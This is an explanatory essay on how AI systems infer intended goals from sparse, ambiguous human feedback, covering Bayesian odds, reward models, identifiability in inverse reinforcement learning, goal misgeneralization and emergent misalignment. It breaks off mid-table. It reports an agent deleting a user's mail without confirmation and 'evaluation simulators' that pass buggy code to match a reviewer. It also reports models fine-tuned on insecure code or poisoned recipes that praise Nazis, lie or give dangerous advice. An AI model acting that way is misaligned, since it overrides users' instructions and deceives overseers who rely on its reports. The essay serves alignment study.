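# What AI systems should infer from sparse feedback that rarely disambiguates intent

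## Why can a thousand approvals leave a goal undecided?

Many AI systems learn what to do from human feedback, such as a choice between two answers, a thumbs-up, a correction or a written instruction. They treat this feedback as evidence of what the person wants, but it is usually sparse, and most of it fits more than one possible goal. Each goal that fits the feedback so far is a *candidate goal*, and the one the person actually has is the *intended goal*. A *proxy goal* calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training cases but not all, so a system can receive steady approval while pursuing the wrong goal.

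### An assistant that deletes email

Suppose an assistant tidies a user's inbox by deleting some messages and keeping the rest. She wants it to follow either the dealt-with rule, which deletes messages once she has dealt with them, or the one-month rule, which deletes messages once they are more than a month old. The two rules agree on 98% of her messages, because she has dealt with most of her old mail and hasn't dealt with most of her new mail. They disagree on the other 2%, such as an unpaid invoice from last spring or a lunch invitation she answered this morning. Each of these messages is a *disambiguating case*, where the candidate goals require different behaviour, so feedback on it can distinguish between them.

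The user is attentive but makes slips. She approves a right action with probability 0.95 and a wrong one with probability 0.05.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has a simple form when there are two candidates:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable the first candidate was than the second before the feedback. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the feedback is under the first candidate than under the second. Multiplying them gives the odds after the feedback, and the corresponding probabilities are the *posterior*.

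Start at even odds, 1 to 1. The assistant deletes a two-month-old newsletter that the user has already read, and she approves. Deletion was right under the dealt-with rule, so her approval had probability 0.95. It was right under the one-month rule too, so the probability was again 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, and the odds stay where they were. A thousand approvals of this kind multiply the odds by 1 a thousand times. (A mistaken disapproval would do no more, since 0.05/0.05 is also 1.)

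Now the assistant deletes the unpaid invoice, and she approves. That approval had probability 0.95 under the one-month rule and 0.05 under the dealt-with rule, a ratio of 19. The odds therefore move from even to 19 to 1 in favor of the one-month rule, which gives it a probability of 95%. Disapproval would have moved the odds just as far toward the dealt-with rule.

Evidence always bears on a particular pair of candidate goals. The thousand approvals are strong evidence against a goal such as keeping every newsletter, but they don't help choose between these two rules. Over a random run of messages, the overall approval rate would be 95% for an assistant following the right rule and 93.2% for one following the wrong rule. With 300 ratings, sampling error is more than a percentage point, so the gap could easily go unnoticed.

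### How long the wait is

If messages arrive at random, the chance that *n* in a row all fall where the rules agree is 0.98 to the power *n*. The assistant therefore needs 149 messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disambiguating case. If only one action in ten draws feedback, the chance that a given message is disambiguating and gets a response is 0.002, and the assistant needs about 1,500 messages for a 95% chance of receiving feedback on at least one such case.

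Users probably rate far fewer than one in ten responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. At that rate the email assistant would need roughly 25,000 messages, but the average developer in the sample produced only 97 turns over the nine weeks. Feedback seems similarly rare in consumer products. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts positive feedback at 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation, so how much to infer from silence is a separate question.

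A thousand ratings on *random* messages would settle the email case, because about twenty of them would land on disputed messages. Ratings that aren't random may miss those messages. An assistant may begin on a folder of old newsletters, or the user may check only the deletions she finds easy to judge. Trials also tend to start with easy material. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts how Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, tested the agent OpenClaw on a small "toy" email list with an instruction to confirm before acting. When she then gave it her full inbox, it began deleting her mail. Unlike in the email case, no rival goal was involved. The agent lost the instruction because the full inbox was too large. But here too, the early trial could not reveal the problem, because an agent that would lose the instruction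 in a full inbox behaves the same on a short list as one that would keep it.

### Reward functions, reward models and policies

To automate this kind of inference, researchers write a goal as a *reward function*, a rule that scores situations or behaviour. For the dealt-with rule, it might give +1 for deleting a finished message and −1 for deleting an unfinished one. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, and training adjusts it to score well. Usually nobody can write the reward function in full, so engineers train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would score behaviour, and use its predictions instead.

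*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that these parts could work together at scale. Its agents played Atari games and moved simulated robots without seeing the score. In each *pairwise comparison*, a person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, called a tie or declined to judge. A reward model learned to predict the choices, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the policy to maximise the predicted reward, and the new behaviour supplied new clips. On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, given in under an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

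People sometimes pick the worse clip, so the reward model needs an account of noisy choice. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply to many kinds of feedback at once:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c leads to, and the sum runs over all the options the person had. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option wins nearly every time. With only two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

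P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted choice between two options depends only on the difference between their rewards. If β times that difference is about 2.94, the person picks the better option 95% of the time. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of a reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

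Under the formula alone, a large enough difference in reward makes an error almost impossible. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the probability of choosing the better option is at most 0.95. The email user example uses the same numbers, so any one comparison can change the odds by a factor of at most 19.

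### How feedback reaches systems

Comparisons are only one kind of feedback. Jeon and colleagues propose reading every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody laid the options out. Someone who corrects a robot's path has chosen the new path over the old one, and someone who switches the robot off has chosen a stationary robot over whatever it was about to do. When the email user restores a deleted message, she has likewise chosen an inbox with the message over one without it.

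An instruction is a choice among the things the speaker might have said. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. A written reward function also counts as evidence under this reading, because its designer picked it for the behaviour it produced in the situations at hand. If each signal has a choice probability and the signals are independent given the goal, the probabilities multiply and Bayes' rule applies as it did for the email. The weak point is that the system mostly has to guess the set of options, and a wrong guess makes the likelihood ratio wrong.

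Liu and colleagues describe a standard sequence for training large language models. Developers first train the model on good example answers, then fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons, then adjust the language model to score well without straying far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons, though it still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers also use other AI models to make the comparisons, and in mathematics and coding an automatic checker can often replace the judge. After release, users add looser feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) divides it into repeating or rephrasing a request, correcting an error, complaining without a correction, asking whether the assistant is sure, and expressing thanks.

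### Scarce, noisy and non-discriminating feedback

Feedback can fall short because there is too little of it, because it contains errors, or because it would have been the same under every candidate goal. These problems look similar from outside because each leaves the system unsure, but they need different remedies.

Sparse feedback only makes the assistant wait longer. If the email user reacts to one action in ten, the assistant waits ten times as long for a reaction to a disputed message. Feedback that is easier to collect shortens the wait. Nam and colleagues used a language model to infer satisfaction or annoyance from developers' next messages and found a signal in about 8% of turns. At that rate the email assistant would wait for about 1,900 messages instead of 25,000. The labels matched human judgement in only 75% of the cases checked, so some of the extra feedback was noise.

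Noisy feedback has to be repeated more often before it settles which goal the user has. If a careless user judges correctly only 60% of the time, one answer on a disputed message shifts the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Right answers have to outnumber wrong ones by eight before the odds pass 19 to 1, which takes forty answers on average. Collecting forty is a nuisance, particularly if disputed messages are rare, but the method still works if the errors are independent. If a user misreads the same kind of message in the same way every time, the assistant will grow more confident in the wrong goal.

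If feedback can't distinguish between the possible rules, more feedback or more accurate feedback of the same kind won't help. Even if the email user approved every right action and no wrong one, and rated a million messages on which the rules agree, each rating would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the relative odds of the rules unchanged.

Suppose the reward for deleting a message is a weighted sum of two features, with weight *a* on whether the user has dealt with the message and weight *b* on whether it is over a month old. The dealt-with rule puts all the weight on *a*, the one-month rule puts it all on *b*, and a half-and-half mixture is also possible. If every message in the data has both features or neither, the reward for deleting depends only on the sum *a* + *b*. Feedback can then determine that sum to any precision without showing how it is split between *a* and *b*. The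 formula that Liu and colleagues give for the information in a comparison has the same implication, because a comparison adds information only along the direction in which its two options differ.

A person can answer confidently without telling the system what it needs to know. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. A person who prefers the path around the rug to the path across it rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug. If both paths end at the goal, the answer gives no information about whether reaching the goal matters. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee and is unsure how far to keep from a person. The paper models a user who attends only to the features in doubt, so a comparison between two motions that match on those features "produces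 no information at all".

Plentiful signals often leave the goal undecided. In a sample of 400,000 turns, Hong and colleagues found that actions such as sharing an answer far outnumbered explicit ratings, but a user may share an answer because it is good or to complain about it. AI judges have a related limit. They can't settle a disputed point by labeling a million pairs overnight if no pair differs on that point.

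How much this matters in practice depends on how often random questions test the disputed point. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test in which an agent must reach a goal without touching lava. Stepping on lava carries a weight of −8, by far the largest in the reward function. Yet two randomly drawn paths seldom differ in whether they touch lava, so many comparisons gave the learner no information about it. Emergency stops were more informative because they clustered just before the agent stepped onto the lava. When a teacher instead chose room layouts and feedback to expose different parts of the reward function, the learner's mistakes in unseen layouts fell almost to zero on the same budget. That teacher already knew the true reward function, which no real system does when it is trying to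 learn one.

Larian and colleagues also prove that more feedback alone cannot always identify the intended goal. If two environments share one intended reward function, but the second allows contrasts between features that the first does not, then some wrong reward function will fit every possible piece of feedback from the first environment, and feedback from the second will rule it out. In that case, the system needs feedback from a different situation rather than more from the old one, although even feedback from every situation would leave some differences between goals unresolved.

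## Which differences between goals can feedback never reveal?

Several goals may fit even unlimited, error-free feedback. A goal is *identifiable* from a kind of feedback if enough of that feedback would single it out. Most of the theory comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of inferring the reward function behind someone's behaviour.

### One environment, infinitely many reward functions

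Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal, so that no other policy would earn more in the long run. In the simplest version of the problem, the learner knows what the person would do in every state of one environment, and the person never makes a mistake. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the resulting theorem. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

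(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state. P_π gives the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and P_a gives them if the person takes action a instead. I is the identity matrix, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to someone who follows the policy. The inequality therefore requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

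Suppose a person has two rooms, a study and a kitchen, and at each step can stay or switch. She goes from the study to the kitchen and stays there. The inequalities then require only that the kitchen's reward be at least as high as the study's. Rewards of 0 for the study and 1 for the kitchen satisfy this condition, but so do 5 and 6, −100 and 3, or 0 and 0.

The constraints are linear, so the reward functions that fit the behaviour form a region with flat sides, usually containing infinitely many of them. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the behaviour doesn't support that choice over the others. Some recent papers, such as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), work with the whole set instead.

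### Differences that another environment would expose

Many of these reward functions express the same preferences in different units. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 points to every state, leaves the best policy unchanged in every possible environment. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity *representational*, and a convention is enough to remove it. They shift and rescale each reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). In the two-room example, every reward function that fits then becomes 0 for the study and 1 for the kitchen, except those that assign both rooms the same reward.

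No observation can rule out indifference, because someone who values all states equally may do anything, including exactly what a person with strong preferences would do. Amin and Singh therefore require a learner to find the right reward function only if the person has preferences.

Ambiguity is *experimental* when the same behaviour is optimal under two reward functions in the observed environment, but different behaviour would be optimal in another. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path allows it. Adding walls can distinguish these cases by changing the distances to x and y. If the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y must be rewarding, and the distances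 at which the agent switches show how much y is worth compared with x.

Feedback cannot distinguish the two email rules on the 98% of messages where they agree, but feedback on a folder of old unpaid invoices would. Doubling the points for every correct deletion would make no difference in any folder.

Amin and Singh prove that a learner free to design its own environments could remove all experimental ambiguity, using a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error the learner will tolerate. The method begins with a knockout tournament. The learner pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair, and the agent's choice shows which state it prefers. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each environment halves the number of remaining states. This continues until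 only the best state is left, and a second tournament finds the worst.

The learner then offers a gamble in each remaining state. The agent can stay, or it can take a chance α of ending up in the worst state and 1 − α of ending up in the best. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 1. Each new environment halves the range that could contain this indifference point, for all the states at once. With 1,000 states and an allowed error of 0.01, the learner would need ten environments to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven to estimate the values of the rest.

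No system has that much control over a person's circumstances, and Amin and Singh call the assumption unrealistic. They also tested a learner that could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. More than a thousand methods watched the agent in a single maze, and even the best one's largest error on any square was typically over 5 points. Only watching the agent in more mazes could remove the ambiguity that caused this error.

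### Changes that each kind of feedback misses

Amin and Singh attach rewards to states. If a reward can also depend on the move from one state to the next, another change becomes undetectable. It is called *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for states where the task ends, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

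Suppose a courier walks from a depot to a bridge and then to a customer, earns 10 on delivery, and has a discount factor of 0.9. At the depot, the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If Φ is 5 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere, reaching the bridge earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the delivery earns 10 − 5 = 5. The trip is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.

The new reward function gives the courier no reason to detour to the bridge, although it seems to describe a courier who likes the bridge. It adds 4.5 for walking from the depot to the bridge and subtracts 5 for walking back. With the second step discounted by 0.9, the round trip adds 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. Along any route, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting point. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount from a given starting point, so the best policy remains the best in any environment with the same discount factor.

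The same ambiguity remains when the demonstrator makes mistakes. For a common model of noisy behaviour, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula in which each way of assigning long-run values to the states yields exactly one reward function that explains what the demonstrator did. The demonstrations therefore leave one number undetermined for each state at each time step. To determine these numbers, the learner needs further assumptions, such as that most rewards are zero.

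Shaping preserves behaviour only under the discount factor used to construct it. If the courier's discount factor were 0.5, the walk to the bridge and back would be worth 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2 under the shaped rewards and 0 under the original ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) use this fact to show that, if rewards depend only on the state and action, noisy demonstrators' behaviour under two discount factors determines the reward up to a constant. Behaviour in sufficiently different environments can also do this.

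*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) extends this analysis to other kinds of feedback. For each kind, it works out which changes to the reward function would leave the data exactly the same, even with infinite data. Some of its results are below. An "episode" runs from a starting state onwards, while a "fragment" is any stretch of behaviour.

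| Feedback | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy (Boltzmann) behaviour in every state | Potential shaping; moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of episodes | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; changes to moves that no episode can reach |
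| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible moves; rescaling; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones because the error rate shows how large a difference is. Suppose a person picks A over B 95% of the time, and B over C 60% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, the reward gap between A and B is then about seven times the gap between B and C. If the person never erred, their choices would reveal only the order of A, B and C. However, the learner can use this information only if it sees each pair often enough to measure the error rate, and if people's errors follow the Boltzmann formula.

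The strong result for fragments also depends on comparing fragments of different lengths, including a single step with no step. If every fragment has the same length, adding a constant to the reward for each step changes none of the comparisons.

### When does the remaining ambiguity matter?

Ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the feedback would lead to the same result in its intended use. Potential shaping doesn't matter for planning the courier's route, because the same route is optimal under the shaped and unshaped rewards, but it does matter for finding out whether the courier enjoys the bridge. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) similarly distinguishes a system that only has to imitate a person, which doesn't need the person's true preferences, from one meant to understand those preferences, which does.

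Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback are enough to work out an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance. Knowing that someone prefers A to B and B to C does not show whether they would choose B over an even chance of A or C.

A change of environment can make harmless ambiguity serious. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and behaviour shows that it is worth 5 on average. The rewards might be 4 for A and 6 for B, but −100 and 110 fit just as well. In a new environment where A happens 90% of the time, the action is worth 4.2 with the first pair and −79 with the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the outcome and the feedback shows only how good actions are on average, the learned reward function may give any value at all to actions whose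 outcome probabilities change.

Combining kinds of feedback helps if each detects changes that the others miss, but within a single environment most kinds miss similar changes. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest using feedback from several environments, which is consistent with Larian and colleagues' result on adding a second environment.

### Preferences and irrationality

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how a person's preferences lead to behaviour. In practice it has to make an assumption about this, usually that people choose the best option apart from random noise. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that the three standard models all amount to this assumption and will be wrong in most situations. Because people also make systematic mistakes, a learner might try to infer both their preferences and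 their irrationality from behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot distinguish between a person's possible goals. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy.

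Further observation would not help, because the proof holds even when the system knows what the person would do in every situation. Acting cautiously would not protect it either. For any policy the system adopts, some reward function fits the evidence and makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Preferring simple explanations of a person's behavior does not rule out absurd ones, because some absurd explanations are very short. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a planner paired with a reward function, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates both. In one absurd explanation, the person wants nothing and the planner outputs the observed policy. In another, the person gets a reward for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner always takes the largest immediate reward. Any explanation, including the true one, contains enough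 information to generate the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into one of these absurd explanations. The absurd explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation.

Reversing the true explanation also fits the feedback. If the email user restores an invoice, she may want to keep it and have chosen well, or she may want to be rid of it and always act against her own interests. Written as a program, the reversed explanation is longer by little more than two minus signs. Asking her wouldn't settle the matter, because her answer is also behaviour, and a user who always acts against her own interests would give a misleading one.

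Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. They argue that it would have to describe human biases in great detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. This is plausible, but the problem of the reversed goal doesn't depend on it, because even if the true explanation were the shortest possible, its reverse would be nearly as short.

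The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language. In a contrived language, a single symbol could stand for the true explanation, and choosing the simplest explanation would then select it. Even in a reasonable language, explanations of nearly the same length may differ substantially in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if the reversed goal took ten more bits to describe, it would be about a thousand times less probable. But the true goal might have the longer program, and since both explanations predict the same behaviour, no observation would correct the odds.

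Yet people infer each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree on what those wishes are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They hope a few such *normative assumptions* would let a system infer the rest.

The email example suggests that quite weak assumptions about the user can be enough for an assistant to learn from feedback. Her approval of the invoice's deletion favoured the one-month rule by 19 to 1 because she approves right actions 95% of the time. If she were perverse and approved *wrong* actions 95% of the time, the same approval would favour the dealt-with rule by 19 to 1. An assistant that thought both kinds of user equally likely would learn nothing from it. But if the assistant thinks there is only a 1% chance that she is perverse, her approval still favours the one-month rule by about 16 to 1.

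The thousand approvals on which the rules agree are now useful too. If one of the two rules is right, and she keeps approving deletions that both rules require, then she isn't perversely choosing against her own goal. We can't infer this if she might want the exact opposite of either rule.

A system can also learn a model of human irrationality from data, an approach Skalse credits to Shah and colleagues (2019). Skalse expects every such model to contain some error, and warns that a slight one might cause a large error in the inferred reward.

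Inspecting how an agent makes decisions could provide evidence that its behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine two programs that might control Alice's play in poker against Bob. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls the bet if the chance is above half, because Alice wants to win money. The other estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is *below* half, because Alice wants Bob to win. Both programs call on the same hand. Reading the code would show which goal Alice has, provided the variables mean what their names suggest.

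### Honest answers and predicted verdicts

AI systems may come to know things that the people who train them cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a system to report honestly what it believes about such things, where its belief is whatever its internal model of the world makes most probable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with code review. Developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using verdicts from a human engineer who is right about every piece of code in the training data. The system could learn to give the correct verdict or to predict the engineer's verdict, and either would earn full reward. The two behaviors differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, where a system that predicts the engineer would pass the code even if it had detected the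 bug.

Friedl and colleagues call such a system an *evaluation simulator*. They consider training that doesn't favor any one of the agents that perform optimally on the training data. They prove that such training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. This is because the same policies are optimal throughout training whether the reward is for true answers or for matching the evaluator. They also prove a more general lemma. If the training situations don't separate the intended goal from a very different one, such training may lead to *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations.

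Predictable mistakes by the evaluator make the problem worse. Suppose the engineer judges 1,000 ordinary pieces of code correctly but passes ten others containing a kind of faulty loop that the engineer always misses. An honest reviewer agrees with 1,000 of the 1,010 verdicts, and an evaluation simulator agrees with all of them. The ten faulty loops are disambiguating cases, but the feedback on them rewards the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the system cannot predict them.

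If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the impossibility result shows only that developers cannot be certain of getting an honest system, and leaves open how likely a dishonest one is. It also depends on the premise of indifference, that for all the developers know, training might produce either agent. The theorem would not apply to a method that reliably favoured honest agents, but the training rewards are the same for both agents, so developers could not use them to confirm that a method does this. Demanding greater skill wouldn't help either, since an honest reviewer and an evaluation simulator can be equally skilled.

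The theorem also applies only to feedback on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could base feedback on interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. As with Alice's poker programs, researchers would have to know what the internal parts mean, well enough to distinguish a representation of "this code is broken" from one of "the engineer will reject this code".

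Developers could also give the evaluator more information, for instance by planting subtle bugs themselves so that they know the right verdict without having to find the bug. Training on this code would penalise a system that predicts what an unaided engineer would say. But a system could still learn to predict what the better-informed developers would say, which would differ from an honest answer wherever the code contained a bug they had neither planted nor noticed.

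## What do trained systems do when the data fit several goals?

Ordinary training adjusts a single network until it scores well on the training data. This gives the developer one policy, not a posterior over goals or a list of the other goals that would have scored just as well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a network's parameters that perform equally well in training but differently afterwards. Which one training finds depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts from, and partly on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a particular architecture and training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Inductive bias works like a prior that nobody chose. It favors some of the goals that fit the data over others, and the training score is the same whichever goal the network learns. Keeping track of several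 candidate goals requires additional steps, such as training several models and comparing them.

### The coin at the end of the level

Proofs show that ambiguous training can produce the wrong goal, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations that it does. The best-known one used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns a reward. A program generated the levels, so they varied a good deal, but in training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent that aimed for the coin would therefore earn the same reward in every training level as one that aimed for the right-hand end.

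The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It did not ignore the coin entirely, since it missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. The agent's behaviour also fitted the goal of reaching the tall wall, but further tests favoured "move right".

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer, and more such levels reduced it further. The reward function had been correct, but the original levels, despite their varied layouts, included no case that distinguished the intended goal from the alternatives.

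A disambiguating case also has to make the agent do worse if it pursues the proxy goal. In a maze game from the same paper, the agent had to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner. The agents still relied on the location unless the region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner brought them close to the cheese.

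### Why a proxy goal can be easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues expect proxy goals to have two advantages. A proxy goal may depend on features that are simpler or that the network learns more readily. For example, an agent can run to the right without learning what a coin looks like. A proxy goal may also be denser, giving more frequent signs of progress. In another of their games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless. The researchers compare this with evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced humans who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

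It is hard to predict which feature a trained network will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape, so the tendency to follow colour came from the learner. This was a failure only if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the reward did not specify which.

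Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters that had received no reward for the task. They gave it ten sample dialogues about arithmetic expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. In each one, the computer asked the user for the unknown values and then gave the answer. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns, so the samples fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask something before you answer". Given 6 + 2, the model responded, "What's 6?" It made this mistake even though the prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known.

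Another of their examples shows that a trained policy may retain little uncertainty about which goal was intended. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot and received repeated penalties, even though its inputs included the rewards it had received. A system that still considered both "follow the bot" and "visit the spheres in the right order" possible goals would have treated the first penalty as strong evidence for the second.

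### Language models trained on flawed answers

Developers often train a language model further on a smaller set of example answers, which is called *fine-tuning*. The examples show what to answer but seldom why. Suppose the assistant in the examples repeatedly returns code with a security hole and never mentions it. It could have one bad coding habit, be careless in general, or want to harm the user.

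In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on insecure code also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. The models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This is called *emergent misalignment*. Harmless training answers can also cause it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by training on examples in which the assistant had odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

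How far the bad behaviour spreads depends on what else is in the data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) generated 6,000 recipes, half of them for fish, and put a poisonous ingredient in every fish dish and no other. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The narrowest rule that fits the data is to poison fish recipes, but the model had learned something broader that was still related to the sea.

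In the same paper, researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to general questions were misaligned, and at most 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. When the researchers added a *system prompt* (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code, they were still 22.3% and 31.2%. Training afterwards on another 10,000 helpful chats did not eliminate the misaligned answers.

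Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels worked in CoinRun because those levels were the same kind as the others, whereas the many helpful chats failed because they looked nothing like the code. A model that always behaves well and one that misbehaves only when a request looks like programming are equally likely to behave well in a chat. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and more chats would not have helped.

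Giving an innocent reason for the request did change the result. Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, and found no emergent misalignment. According to Tan and colleagues, these models write insecure code about as often as models trained without the educational requests, so the stated reason affected what the models learned besides writing insecure code. But with the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", a small fraction of the models' answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4.1.

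### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025, Tan and colleagues turned this observation into a training method, as did Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in separate papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer starts with data that teach a wanted trait along with an unwanted one, and adds an instruction requesting the unwanted trait in front of the training examples, leaving the answers unchanged. The developer then fine-tunes the model as usual and removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. Since the instruction already accounts for the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it as a general habit.

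Tan and colleagues first tried this on harmless traits. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 maths problems answered in all-capitals Spanish. The data contained no English in capitals and no Spanish in normal case. The table shows how often the trained models produced each of these when told only to be helpful and concise.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
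|---|---|---|
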